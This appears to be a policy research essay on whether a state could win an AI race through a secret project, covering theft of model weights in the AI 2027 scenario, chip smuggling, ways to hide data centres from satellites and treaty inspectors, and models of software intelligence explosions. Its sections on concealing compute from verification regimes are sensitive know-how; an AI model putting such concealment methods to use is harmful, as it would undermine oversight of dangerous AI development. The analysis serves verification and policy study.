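A country with fewer chips than the United States might still give one project more compute than any single American company has, if it made all its laboratories pool their chips. But the United States could do the same. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to seize the data centres of the trailing American companies and give them to the leading one, OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent.

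The secret project might also have made discoveries of its own. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying helps a laggard catch up but can hardly help a leader extend its lead, except in areas where the leader is behind. That exception could matter a great deal between projects at nearly the same stage, because each has probably found things the other missed. Suppose the secret project and a company have each discovered ten useful methods, six of which are the same. If the project steals the company's other four, it will have fourteen methods to the company's ten.

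The size of this advantage depends on how much each method contributes. If each one cuts the compute needed for a given result by a fifth, and their effects multiply, four extra methods would make the project's chips about 2.4 times as effective as the company's. The project would be well ahead if it had as many chips as the company. With a fifth as many, it would have about half the company's effective compute and would need eight extra methods in total to overtake it. Real methods overlap, so their combined effect is probably smaller. This is still the most plausible way for theft to put a rival ahead, but it only works if the secret project does excellent research of its own.

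A secret project could also save time by skipping safety checks, as Aschenbrenner expects China to do. If it runs each new model without delay, it gains time on a rival that tests every model for weeks. But the time saved has to exceed the time lost through having fewer chips. A project that works half as fast as its rival can keep up only if checks halt the rival's progress half the time, and one that works a fifth as fast can keep up only if they halt it four-fifths of the time.

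The thief's last option is to slow the victim down by sabotage, but the side with better AI is probably also better at cyberattacks. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes that by December 2027 American sabotage would slow the Chinese project by 40 per cent, while Chinese sabotage would slow the American one by only 5 per cent. These figures are based partly on a poll in which ten people at a security workshop estimated how much better America's AI would have to be at hacking to extend the country's lead by a month within three months. On average they thought it would have to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as China's could. Ten guesses are not much evidence, but a thief that has just drawn level by copying its victim's model has no such advantage in hacking, and it may have provoked the victim into attacking first.

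### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025, shows how these assumptions can work together. Its authors have since said that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI but earlier than their median estimates.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain in the middle of 2026, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. China's leaders think they may be able to steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They can take the current model or wait for a better one that might be harder to get. They wait, and in February 2027 their spies steal Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research.

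OpenBrain detects the theft almost immediately. The American government sends military and intelligence staff to strengthen OpenBrain's security and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because China has already isolated much of its compute. By March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped OpenBrain make the breakthroughs behind its next model, Agent-3.

In August DeepCent has 10 per cent of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20 per cent, and all the American companies together have 70 per cent. DeepCent is working at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, and is two months behind. Its last spy in OpenBrain sent home the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before being caught by the Americans. From then on, DeepCent has to train its own models.

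DeepCent cuts its lag from six months to two, but it falls further behind in technology because OpenBrain's research is much faster by then. In the story, AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.5 in early 2026, by 10 in June 2027 and by 25 in August 2027. At those rates, the six-month lag of 2026 represents about nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress, while the two-month lag of 2027 represents between 20 and 50 months.

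Dean lists the speeds assumed for each side as multiples of the speed of algorithmic progress without AI. The last column is the first figure divided by the second.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

The theft happens between the first two rows. DeepCent's research speed more than doubles, and the ratio of OpenBrain's speed to DeepCent's falls slightly. Four months later that ratio has doubled, and by the end of the year OpenBrain is working five times as fast as DeepCent. The last row comes from the version of the story in which both countries keep racing.

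None of this is evidence about what a theft would do, because the lag follows largely from the compute shares, theft date and research speeds that the authors chose. They also left out a second theft, though one of them later said in an online discussion that it was a toss-up whether China would steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. They did so partly because a project only two or three months behind would gain little from another long and difficult operation. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario with the same fictional companies, also has DeepCent steal Agent-2 when it is more than six months behind. Its use of the same theft shows that these forecasters find the theft plausible, but it is not independent support for the idea.

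AI 2027 makes the trade-offs explicit, so readers who think China will have as much compute as OpenBrain, or that chips will matter less than the scenario assumes, can see which numbers to change. With equal compute and the same stolen model, DeepCent would have had no obvious reason to fall behind again.

### Does theft prevent a decisive lead or create one?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that theft makes a decisive lead less likely. They argue that as long as laboratories cannot keep capable states out, a skilled competitor can always catch up, so nobody is likely to gain a huge advantage in capability.

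Aschenbrenner fears the opposite. Perhaps his greatest worry is that China will steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. Even if China had been far behind, he thinks catching up at that moment might be enough for it to win, since it might also be able to build data centres faster.

Both arguments imply that the leader loses its lead on the day of the theft. They differ about what happens afterwards, which depends largely on whether the thief can steal again. Suppose a state steals its rival's latest model every three months, needs two weeks to get each one running, and makes no progress of its own. It will always be between two weeks and three and a half months behind. These thefts would never put it ahead, but in a slow takeoff they would keep the race close and prevent the leader from dominating, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect.

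In a fast takeoff, the same thief would fall much further behind. If research were moving 25 times as fast as usual, three and a half months would contain more than seven years of ordinary progress. Spying probably wouldn't speed up nearly as much, because it depends partly on people who need time to win trust and gain access. Repeated theft is therefore least able to prevent a decisive lead in a fast takeoff, which is also when such a lead is most likely.

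Aschenbrenner's argument needs only one theft, but the spies must steal the model after it can do research by itself and before the victim has moved on to something much better. The thief must then outpace a rival that has the same model and, in most forecasts, more chips. He argues that China could do this through its supposed ability to build faster and its willingness to take risks. China would have those advantages without a theft, so the theft matters because it brings China close enough to use them.

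A victim of theft can steal back, which strengthens the case that nobody will stay far ahead. If a secret project used stolen weights to take the lead, its own weights would become the most valuable target in the world, and the Americans have very capable spies. But they can only steal from a project they know about, so a secret leader may have no one trying to break in, whereas a public leader such as OpenBrain has to defend itself against everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is therefore weaker when applied to a hidden project, and it gets weaker the longer the project stays hidden.

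## Whether a large AI project can be kept secret

How long a state can keep an AI project secret depends partly on whether it is trying to hide the project's existence, size or progress. Rivals may know about the data centres, and even how many chips they contain, without knowing what runs in them or how capable the models are.

Progress is the easiest part of an AI project to hide. A data centre takes months or years to build and gives off heat while it runs, but a better training method may be a few pages of code. Adopting the method doesn't change how the building looks from above, and barely changes its electricity use, because the chips were already busy. If two years of secret progress made compute roughly ten times as effective, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a foreign intelligence service could count a project's chips correctly and still underestimate its effective compute roughly tenfold.

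A state also has to keep some secrets much longer than others. It must hide the project's size for the years it spends building, but it has to hide a breakthrough only until it has used it, which might take days.

### The power a secret project would draw

Electricity use gives a rough idea of how conspicuous a project would be. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that Colossus, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, needed about 300 megawatts (MW) in March 2025, as much power as 250,000 American households use. It had about 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips at the time, so it needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

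Cryptocurrency mines are a good comparison because they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an official count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW, and the largest can draw up to 500 MW.

| Chips | Power at 1.5 kW per chip | American households | Cryptocurrency mines |
|---|---|---|---|
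| 10,000 | 15 MW | 12,500 | A fifth of an average one |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 125,000 | Two average ones |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 MW | 1,250,000 | Three of the largest |

A cluster of 10,000 chips would pass for an ordinary factory. One with 100,000 would be a major customer for any power company, but smelters, chip factories and chemical plants also draw large, steady loads. A million chips would need more power than a large nuclear reactor produces, which would be hard to explain as ordinary industrial use.

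These figures may be a little high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s from the manufacturer's data sheet. Newer chips also do more work per watt. In *Google Omaha* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s and supplies 237 MW to its computing equipment. Epoch AI expects the site to have the capacity of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW by late 2028. At that efficiency, a project with the capacity of 100,000 H100s would need only about 44 MW before cooling.

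### Chip purchases and the Hao Global case

Chip purchases are probably the easiest part of a secret AI project for foreigners to detect, because the manufacturer, its distributors, banks and customs officers each see part of the transaction. A buyer can disguise a purchase by using shell companies or naming a customer in a third country. China can also avoid foreign sellers by using chips from its own factories.

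The US case against Hao Global, a small Texas company, shows what such a purchase can look like. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

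The court documents in Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) put the total at 7,032 chips. The price of one order gives a similar figure. The Wire China reports that Hsu ordered 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s from Lenovo for $55.6 million, or about $23,000 each, and at that price $160 million would buy about 6,900 chips. Together, the 7,032 chips would have drawn about 10.5 MW.

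But 7,032 is the number Hao Global agreed to buy, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts only 1,776 as having reached China, based on the plea deal. The scheme also left conspicuous evidence, since a company dormant since 2014 suddenly began buying advanced hardware and received more than $50 million from firms in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere.

A state that wanted 100,000 chips would need about 14 operations of the size Hsu planned. If each independently had a one in four chance of discovery, the chance that all 14 would escape notice would be only about 2 per cent. However, exposing one smuggler might reveal little about the project the chips were meant for. Smugglers can also work on a much larger scale. Public allegations up to the end of 2025 cover chips with the combined computing capacity of nearly 300,000 H100s, and two cases, involving the server maker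 Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of that total.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined evidence about chips leaving legitimate suppliers with evidence about sellers in China. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central estimate assumes that about a quarter is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those rates may be a poor guide to the work of an intelligence service.

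The estimate suggests that the American government could lose track of enough chips for a large secret project, but this does not mean that China has a hidden cluster of 660,000 chips. Many of the known buyers seem to be ordinary businesses. One broker's $120 million order, which was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, was for a maker of electrical appliances.

### Buildings, electricity and missing researchers

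Any state with access to satellite images can look for data centres without permission. Epoch AI identifies them by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and dates their construction from successive images. Cooling is the most useful clue. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but would need cooling towers or large chillers that buildings this small rarely have. A cluster of 1,000 could use cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 would fit in a shipping container.

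A state could hide the data centre inside an existing factory complex, underground or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that underwater sites could house the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites probably couldn't detect the heat unless the water were very shallow or calm, but underwater microphones might pick up the noise, and maintenance could reveal the site. An underground site would be much easier to maintain, and its builders could disguise the construction as mining. However, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that leading AI projects need data centres so large and hot that states cannot easily put them underground. Both claims could be right, since a cluster of 100,000 chips is now small for a leading project. Epoch AI estimates that xAI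 alone had about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Electricity records would expose a large constant load, but foreign governments normally can't see them unless the power company cooperates or their spies break in. The host government can see them and would have no reason to share them. The government can also keep the project off the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough to power 100,000 chips.

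Anyone who follows the scientific literature can notice when leading researchers stop publishing. This was a more useful sign when companies published more. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that in 2020 OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training, and that in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how performance depends on compute and data. Now that companies keep such results secret, a researcher who stops publishing may simply have changed jobs. A state could also hide its recruitment by having its scientists publish minor or outdated work, or by hiring talented students before anyone abroad has heard of them. It would be harder to hide the disappearance of fifty famous researchers from conferences, social media and their old addresses.

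### How much hidden compute could inspectors find?

Most published estimates come from people designing international agreements on AI, so they assume more cooperation than the defenders in this scenario would get. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to disguise them. Detection becomes much less likely below that size. They base this threshold on a single test, in which an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this evidence is limited and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

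Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state actively hiding its clusters could have sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. They therefore estimate that a single hidden cluster could have at most about a million chips, and probably far fewer, because many different owners are likely to hold the untraced chips.

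But a state could also use chips whose owners are publicly known. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, or roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If the government quietly took over a tenth of that, the project would have more compute than Colossus had in March 2025 and would need no unexplained buildings. Epoch AI's researchers, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, admit that even a perfect analysis of a data centre might not reveal who is using it. An agency relying on satellites would not notice the missing capacity, though the cloud companies' staff and customers might.

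The *AI 2027* forecasters are more optimistic about inspections. Their 2026 proposal, Plan A, would have the United States and China monitor each other's AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. A reader comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the range behind this figure. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could probably obtain 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of cheating.

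Those percentages amount to a large number of chips because the forecasters expect the world to have many more by then. Their median secret project has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before adjusting for the chance that someone discovers it. They also say that they remain very uncertain and that members of their team had different intuitions about hidden projects. The decade applies even less here because it assumes an agreement that severely limits progress in AI methods. Without that agreement, a project that had just stolen an automated AI researcher would have much less left to do.

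A treaty would give inspectors access that spies lack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check suppliers' records for specialised data centre parts and examine building plans for hidden rooms, as international inspectors do with nuclear plants. A state might respond by splitting its project among many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI is promoting its own agreement to halt dangerous AI development, so it has an interest in showing that inspectors could enforce one. Still, every extra site needs technicians, guards and delivery workers, any of whom could reveal the project.

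### Can outsiders see how far a project has got?

Defenders who found the chips would still have to guess how far the project had progressed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, but this depends on knowing when a rival is getting close. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states often won't know.

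Arnold mainly objects that chips, compute and data centres are unreliable measures of progress. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and they are harder to see. He adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that intelligence services would have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying can also make matters worse, because a spy who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival may not be able to tell which the spy is doing.

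A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that superintelligence is near, and attack. It could also make the opposite mistake, overlooking a new kind of model and doing nothing until too late. A state with a secret project would want to encourage this second mistake. Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to appear less advanced than it is. It could do this quite easily by letting its companies publish good models while the state kept better ones to itself.

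His main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials and AI developers in January 2025. It shows that a country can misjudge a rival's progress even when that progress is partly public. DeepSeek was a commercial company that published its models, so the Americans could have followed its work much more easily than that of a military project. Governments could presumably miss secret progress as well, though they might have learned from the surprise and started paying closer attention.

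Others share Arnold's doubts. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the deterrence proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They also think that uncertainty can deter, since a state that doesn't know exactly what would provoke sabotage may stay well short of anything that might. Their reply has some force as a defence of deterrence, but on the question of secrecy they concede that a rival could make progress without the defenders seeing it.

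Their more relevant reply is that most projections give self-improving AI months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act. An intelligence service with a good source inside the project might well notice something in six months, but if the process takes a week, the source may not even have a chance to send a message. The disagreement about observability is therefore partly about takeoff speed, and Arnold has the stronger argument if the lead is only a few days.

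### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project shows that a state can hide the nature of a very large project from most of its workers and legislators, and its scale from wartime enemies. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, and it built towns and some of the largest factories in the world. Most of the workers didn't know what they were making. Congress funded the project largely without knowing what it was, and only a few of its leaders were told in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about the sites but dropped the matter at the request of the Secretary of War. Germany and Japan failed to discover the project's scale. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, some of them at first refused to believe it.

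The Soviet Union learned much more. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British nuclear scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies were already sending reports from Britain, and others later supplied the bomb's design. Secrecy therefore failed against the one rival with sympathisers inside the project, though it worked against countries at war with the United States and most of the American government.

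Unlike the Manhattan Project, a secret AI project would have to hide from satellites and from billions of people with cameras. The Manhattan Project also took place during a world war, which gave the government a reason to censor newspapers, restrict travel and build factories without explaining them. An authoritarian state has some of those powers in peacetime. An AI project can also use the same kinds of buildings and chips as ordinary businesses, whereas uranium enrichment plants had no obvious civilian purpose in 1944. But neither advantage would help much against a spy on the project's staff. The defenders might learn more from one well-placed engineer than from satellite images, especially about how far the project had got.

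### What secrecy costs

A fully secret project has to do without some of the people and equipment that would help it win. It can't advertise for staff, and many good researchers would not want to give up publishing, travelling and talking about their work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a similar problem for an American government project, where strict security clashes with AI labs' culture and their reliance on foreign researchers. A state can offer high salaries or order people to take part, but a reluctant researcher may be less inventive and more likely to defect.

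Secrecy also leaves fewer people to catch mistakes. A public model has millions of users who find its faults, and outside researchers test it for dangerous behaviour. A secret project would have to rely on its own staff, and the rules that stop them from leaking may also stop them from sharing findings with each other. Leo Szilard, a Manhattan Project physicist, complained that such rules slowed the work. Managers who have promised their leaders a victory may also be slow to report that a model is unreliable, and nobody outside the project can contradict them.

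The loss of compute is easier to estimate. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A project that paid double for all its chips would get half as many for the same money, and it couldn't earn any of that back by selling access to its models. In the earlier example of the thief's compute, a company with five times as many chips did research only twice as fast. At that rate, halving a project's chips would slow its research by about a quarter, putting it about 26 days further behind every 100 days. That is more than the lead of a few days that secrecy was supposed to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect that protecting a project against spies and attacks would take resources away from research.

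A state could avoid much of this cost by building its data centres openly, calling them a national cloud service and letting ordinary companies use most of the chips. It would then need to conceal only a few teams and their best models. Rivals would know that the country had the means to build AGI, as they already know about China and the United States, but would have no obvious way to tell that it had pulled ahead by a week.

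## How self-improving AI would change a short lead

A week's lead over a rival is worth very little in most industries, and it could be worth a great deal in AI only if the technology changed enormously within that week. Bostrom therefore compares the length of the lead with the length of the takeoff. In *Superintelligence* he calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

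According to Grace's summary, he also looked at past technology races and found leaders a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A leader that far ahead could complete a fast takeoff before anyone else began one. In a slow takeoff, several projects would be at similar stages for most of it. A three-day lead is much shorter than these historical gaps, so it could separate two projects only if the takeoff, or at least its fastest part, also took days.

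Bostrom thought a second project could begin its takeoff before the first had finished and still lose badly. If progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts just behind may be far less capable than the leader by the time the leader reaches superintelligence. One reader of Grace's notes asked why a follower who could see the leader's code wouldn't simply run it. Another replied that the follower might be slow to accept that its own approach wouldn't win, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. Either delay could easily last longer than three days.

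### If progress is steady

Suppose both projects double their capability every T days, and one is L days ahead. The leader is then 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 3-day lead | Advantage from a 30-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.01 times | 1.12 times |
| 30 days | 1.07 times | 2 times |
| 3 days | 2 times | 1,024 times |

Interpreting these figures requires a definition of "twice as capable". Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count an improvement as a doubling if it raises the AI systems' total research output as much as running twice as many copies would. By this definition, making the software twice as good has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

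A secret project with a fifth of its rival's chips would need software that produces five times as much per chip to match its rival's output. To get that from a three-day lead, the software's capability would have to double about every 31 hours. The hundredfold jump in productivity that Christiano's arithmetic implied for a state with a hundred billion dollars would require a doubling every 11 hours.

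Under the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, the leader's gap widens automatically once AI does the research. With steady exponential growth, only the absolute gap widens. If the leader goes from 10 units of capability to 1,000 while the follower goes from 5 to 500, the gap grows from 5 units to 500, but the leader is still twice as capable and the same number of days ahead. This is true at any constant growth rate. The ratio between two projects on the same path widens only if the growth rate itself increases.

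### If progress accelerates

Growth speeds up if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. A simple equation for this is dS/dt = g·S^(1+φ), where S is capability, t is time, g sets the starting speed and φ measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. If φ is zero, growth is exponential, as before. If φ is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last, and S becomes infinite on a definite date. Real capability can't become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then.

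If the leader is τ days from the date on which its capability would become infinite, and the follower is on the same path L days behind, the follower is τ + L days from its own such date. Solving the equation for both and dividing shows that the leader is ((τ + L)/τ)^(1/φ) times as capable as the follower. With φ = 1, chosen only for illustration, a three-day lead makes the leader 1.01 times as capable when it has 300 days to go, 1.1 times at 30 days, 2 times at 3 days and 4 times at 1 day.

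The lead stays three days long, but it becomes more valuable because the leader gets more done in its last three days than in any earlier three. A lead of days therefore matters only when the remaining growth will also take days, and two projects three days apart could look almost identical until very near the end.

### Would AI research accelerate on the same chips?

Eth and Davidson ask whether AI progress could speed up by itself without more chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. It would be especially fast because nobody would have to wait for factories to make new hardware. They expect that soon after AI can do all AI research work, its output will equal that of millions of excellent human researchers, because the chips that train a model can then run a huge number of copies of it.

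More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easiest improvements come first. Eth and Davidson give the example of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months.

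If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and capability would become infinite after eight months. Doublings speed up if each takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slow down if each takes more.

Eth and Davidson express this condition in terms of r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The φ in the earlier equation measures the same thing, since φ = 1 − 1/r. Setting φ to 1 is an extreme assumption because r would have to be infinite. Ideas would never get harder to find, so the same amount of work would always produce the same percentage improvement.

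The best direct estimate Eth and Davidson cite comes from Epoch AI, which compared progress in image recognition with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best way to allocate resources), 1.6 for learning from less data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards to a best guess of 1 to 4, because these figures leave out later improvements such as fine-tuning and mostly ignore new abilities.

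This evidence makes acceleration plausible but doesn't establish it. The range for image recognition includes values above and below 1, and the upward adjustments, each of which could be as much as a doubling, are largely judgement. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of research, because their quality and equipment changed over the same years.

In Eth and Davidson's example, r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before it. The last column applies the formula above to two projects three days apart, to show how acceleration would affect the lead.

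| Day | Leader's software compared with the start | Advantage from a 3-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1.06 times |
| 61 | 8 times | 1.2 times |
| 76 | 64 times | 2 times |
| 80 | 512 times | 6 times |

For two months the lead hardly matters, and nearly all of the advantage it gives appears in the last week. Even then, a three-day lead would grow into a hundredfold advantage only after the leader's software had improved about 13,000-fold on the same chips, whereas a 30-day lead would need an improvement of about 400-fold. Because a shorter lead needs acceleration to continue much further, it is more likely that progress will hit a limit first.

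What happens when software reaches its limit matters as much as how fast the leader gets there. If software could improve to at most 512 times its starting level, the leader would be about six times as capable as the follower on reaching that limit, and the follower would catch up three days later. The leader would have those three days to do something the follower could not undo.

With r below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so a lead of a few days loses value instead. In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That is still a roughly thirtyfold improvement in under a year, but during the fifth doubling a three-day lead gives an advantage of only about 2 per cent.

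### Limits from compute, experiments and training

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. Past software progress came while compute was growing very quickly, so some of the improvement that Eth and Davidson credit to research may have come from running more and bigger experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute on experiments and only 10 per cent on the final training of its models. If experiments are that important, a million AI researchers added to the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run them.

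Eth and Davidson reply that as software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. They add that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A large supply of AI labour could also design better experiments, catch bugs before they waste a run, and stop a run as soon as the result was clear. They concede that if the best models become vastly larger than today's, an experiment on a model the size of GPT-3 might not be informative.

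Some methods may also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would add nothing until a project had enough compute to use it. Cunningham and colleagues' formula for that case makes the highest capability a project can reach proportional to the square of its compute, so a project with a fifth of its rival's chips would stall at a level 25 times lower, even if it had better ideas. But they suggest that researchers may have developed methods for large models because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of methods.

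Nobody has reliably measured how far researchers can substitute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt by two of their co-authors as inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could randomly vary teams' staff and compute and compare the results, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

Training time is a separate limit, and for a lead of days it may be the most important one. A laboratory that finds a better method may still have to wait weeks for a model that uses it. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient algorithms can also shorten training runs, so the wait might shrink as progress sped up. But a laboratory that uses all of an efficiency gain to shorten training can't also use it to train a more capable model.

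When models improve in steps, a short lead gives an advantage only part of the time. Suppose that each new model takes 30 days to train and is twice as capable as the last, and that one project is three days ahead. The two sides then have equally good models for 27 days of every 30, and the leader's model is twice as good for the other three. The 7 per cent in the earlier table is the average of these two situations. A state that wanted to exploit its lead would have to act as soon as its model finished training, before it had learned much about what the model could do.

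Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half of the compute and AI reduces one part's use to almost nothing, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient, and the other part then limits further gains. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's potential can't become more than twice as fast. A spurt might briefly put one project well ahead, but its rival would go through the same spurt a few days later.

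Acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to speed up on work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming, mathematics and tuning algorithms, than on messier tasks. Gains on such work could be enough to keep AI research accelerating for a while. A secret project might then be several times better than its rival at improving algorithms but only slightly better at running a war or an economy.

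Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to account for both the initial speed-up and the eventual limits. They guess there is about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures cover only software improvements, and more chips would speed up progress further. At three times the usual speed, a three-day lead equals nine days of ordinary progress, and at ten times it equals a month. Neither comes close to a decisive advantage, although progress in the final week may be much faster than the average over the year.

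Davidson and Houlden say that their paper relies heavily on the same earlier estimates of the returns to research as Eth and Davidson's does. If those estimates are too high, both papers probably overestimate how fast software could improve.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research now

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become three to ten times as efficient each year. At those rates, a three-day lead in software gives an efficiency advantage of 1 to 2 per cent. If AI progressed three times as fast, the advantage would be 3 to 6 per cent. A lead of days could become important only if progress sped up far more than that, so its importance depends on whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

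To test for this, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI would have to speed up research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Roughly, they reason that because algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, and the amount of staff and compute behind it has too, doubling the research effort should eventually double efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, that gain must in turn double the research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent more research per point.

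They then compare this threshold with what Anthropic's staff have reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which comes to 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. To meet the threshold of 15 per cent per point, Claude would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

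The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. A 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Faster programming also speeds up only part of research. These problems suggest that the true figure is below 9 per cent, which supports the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

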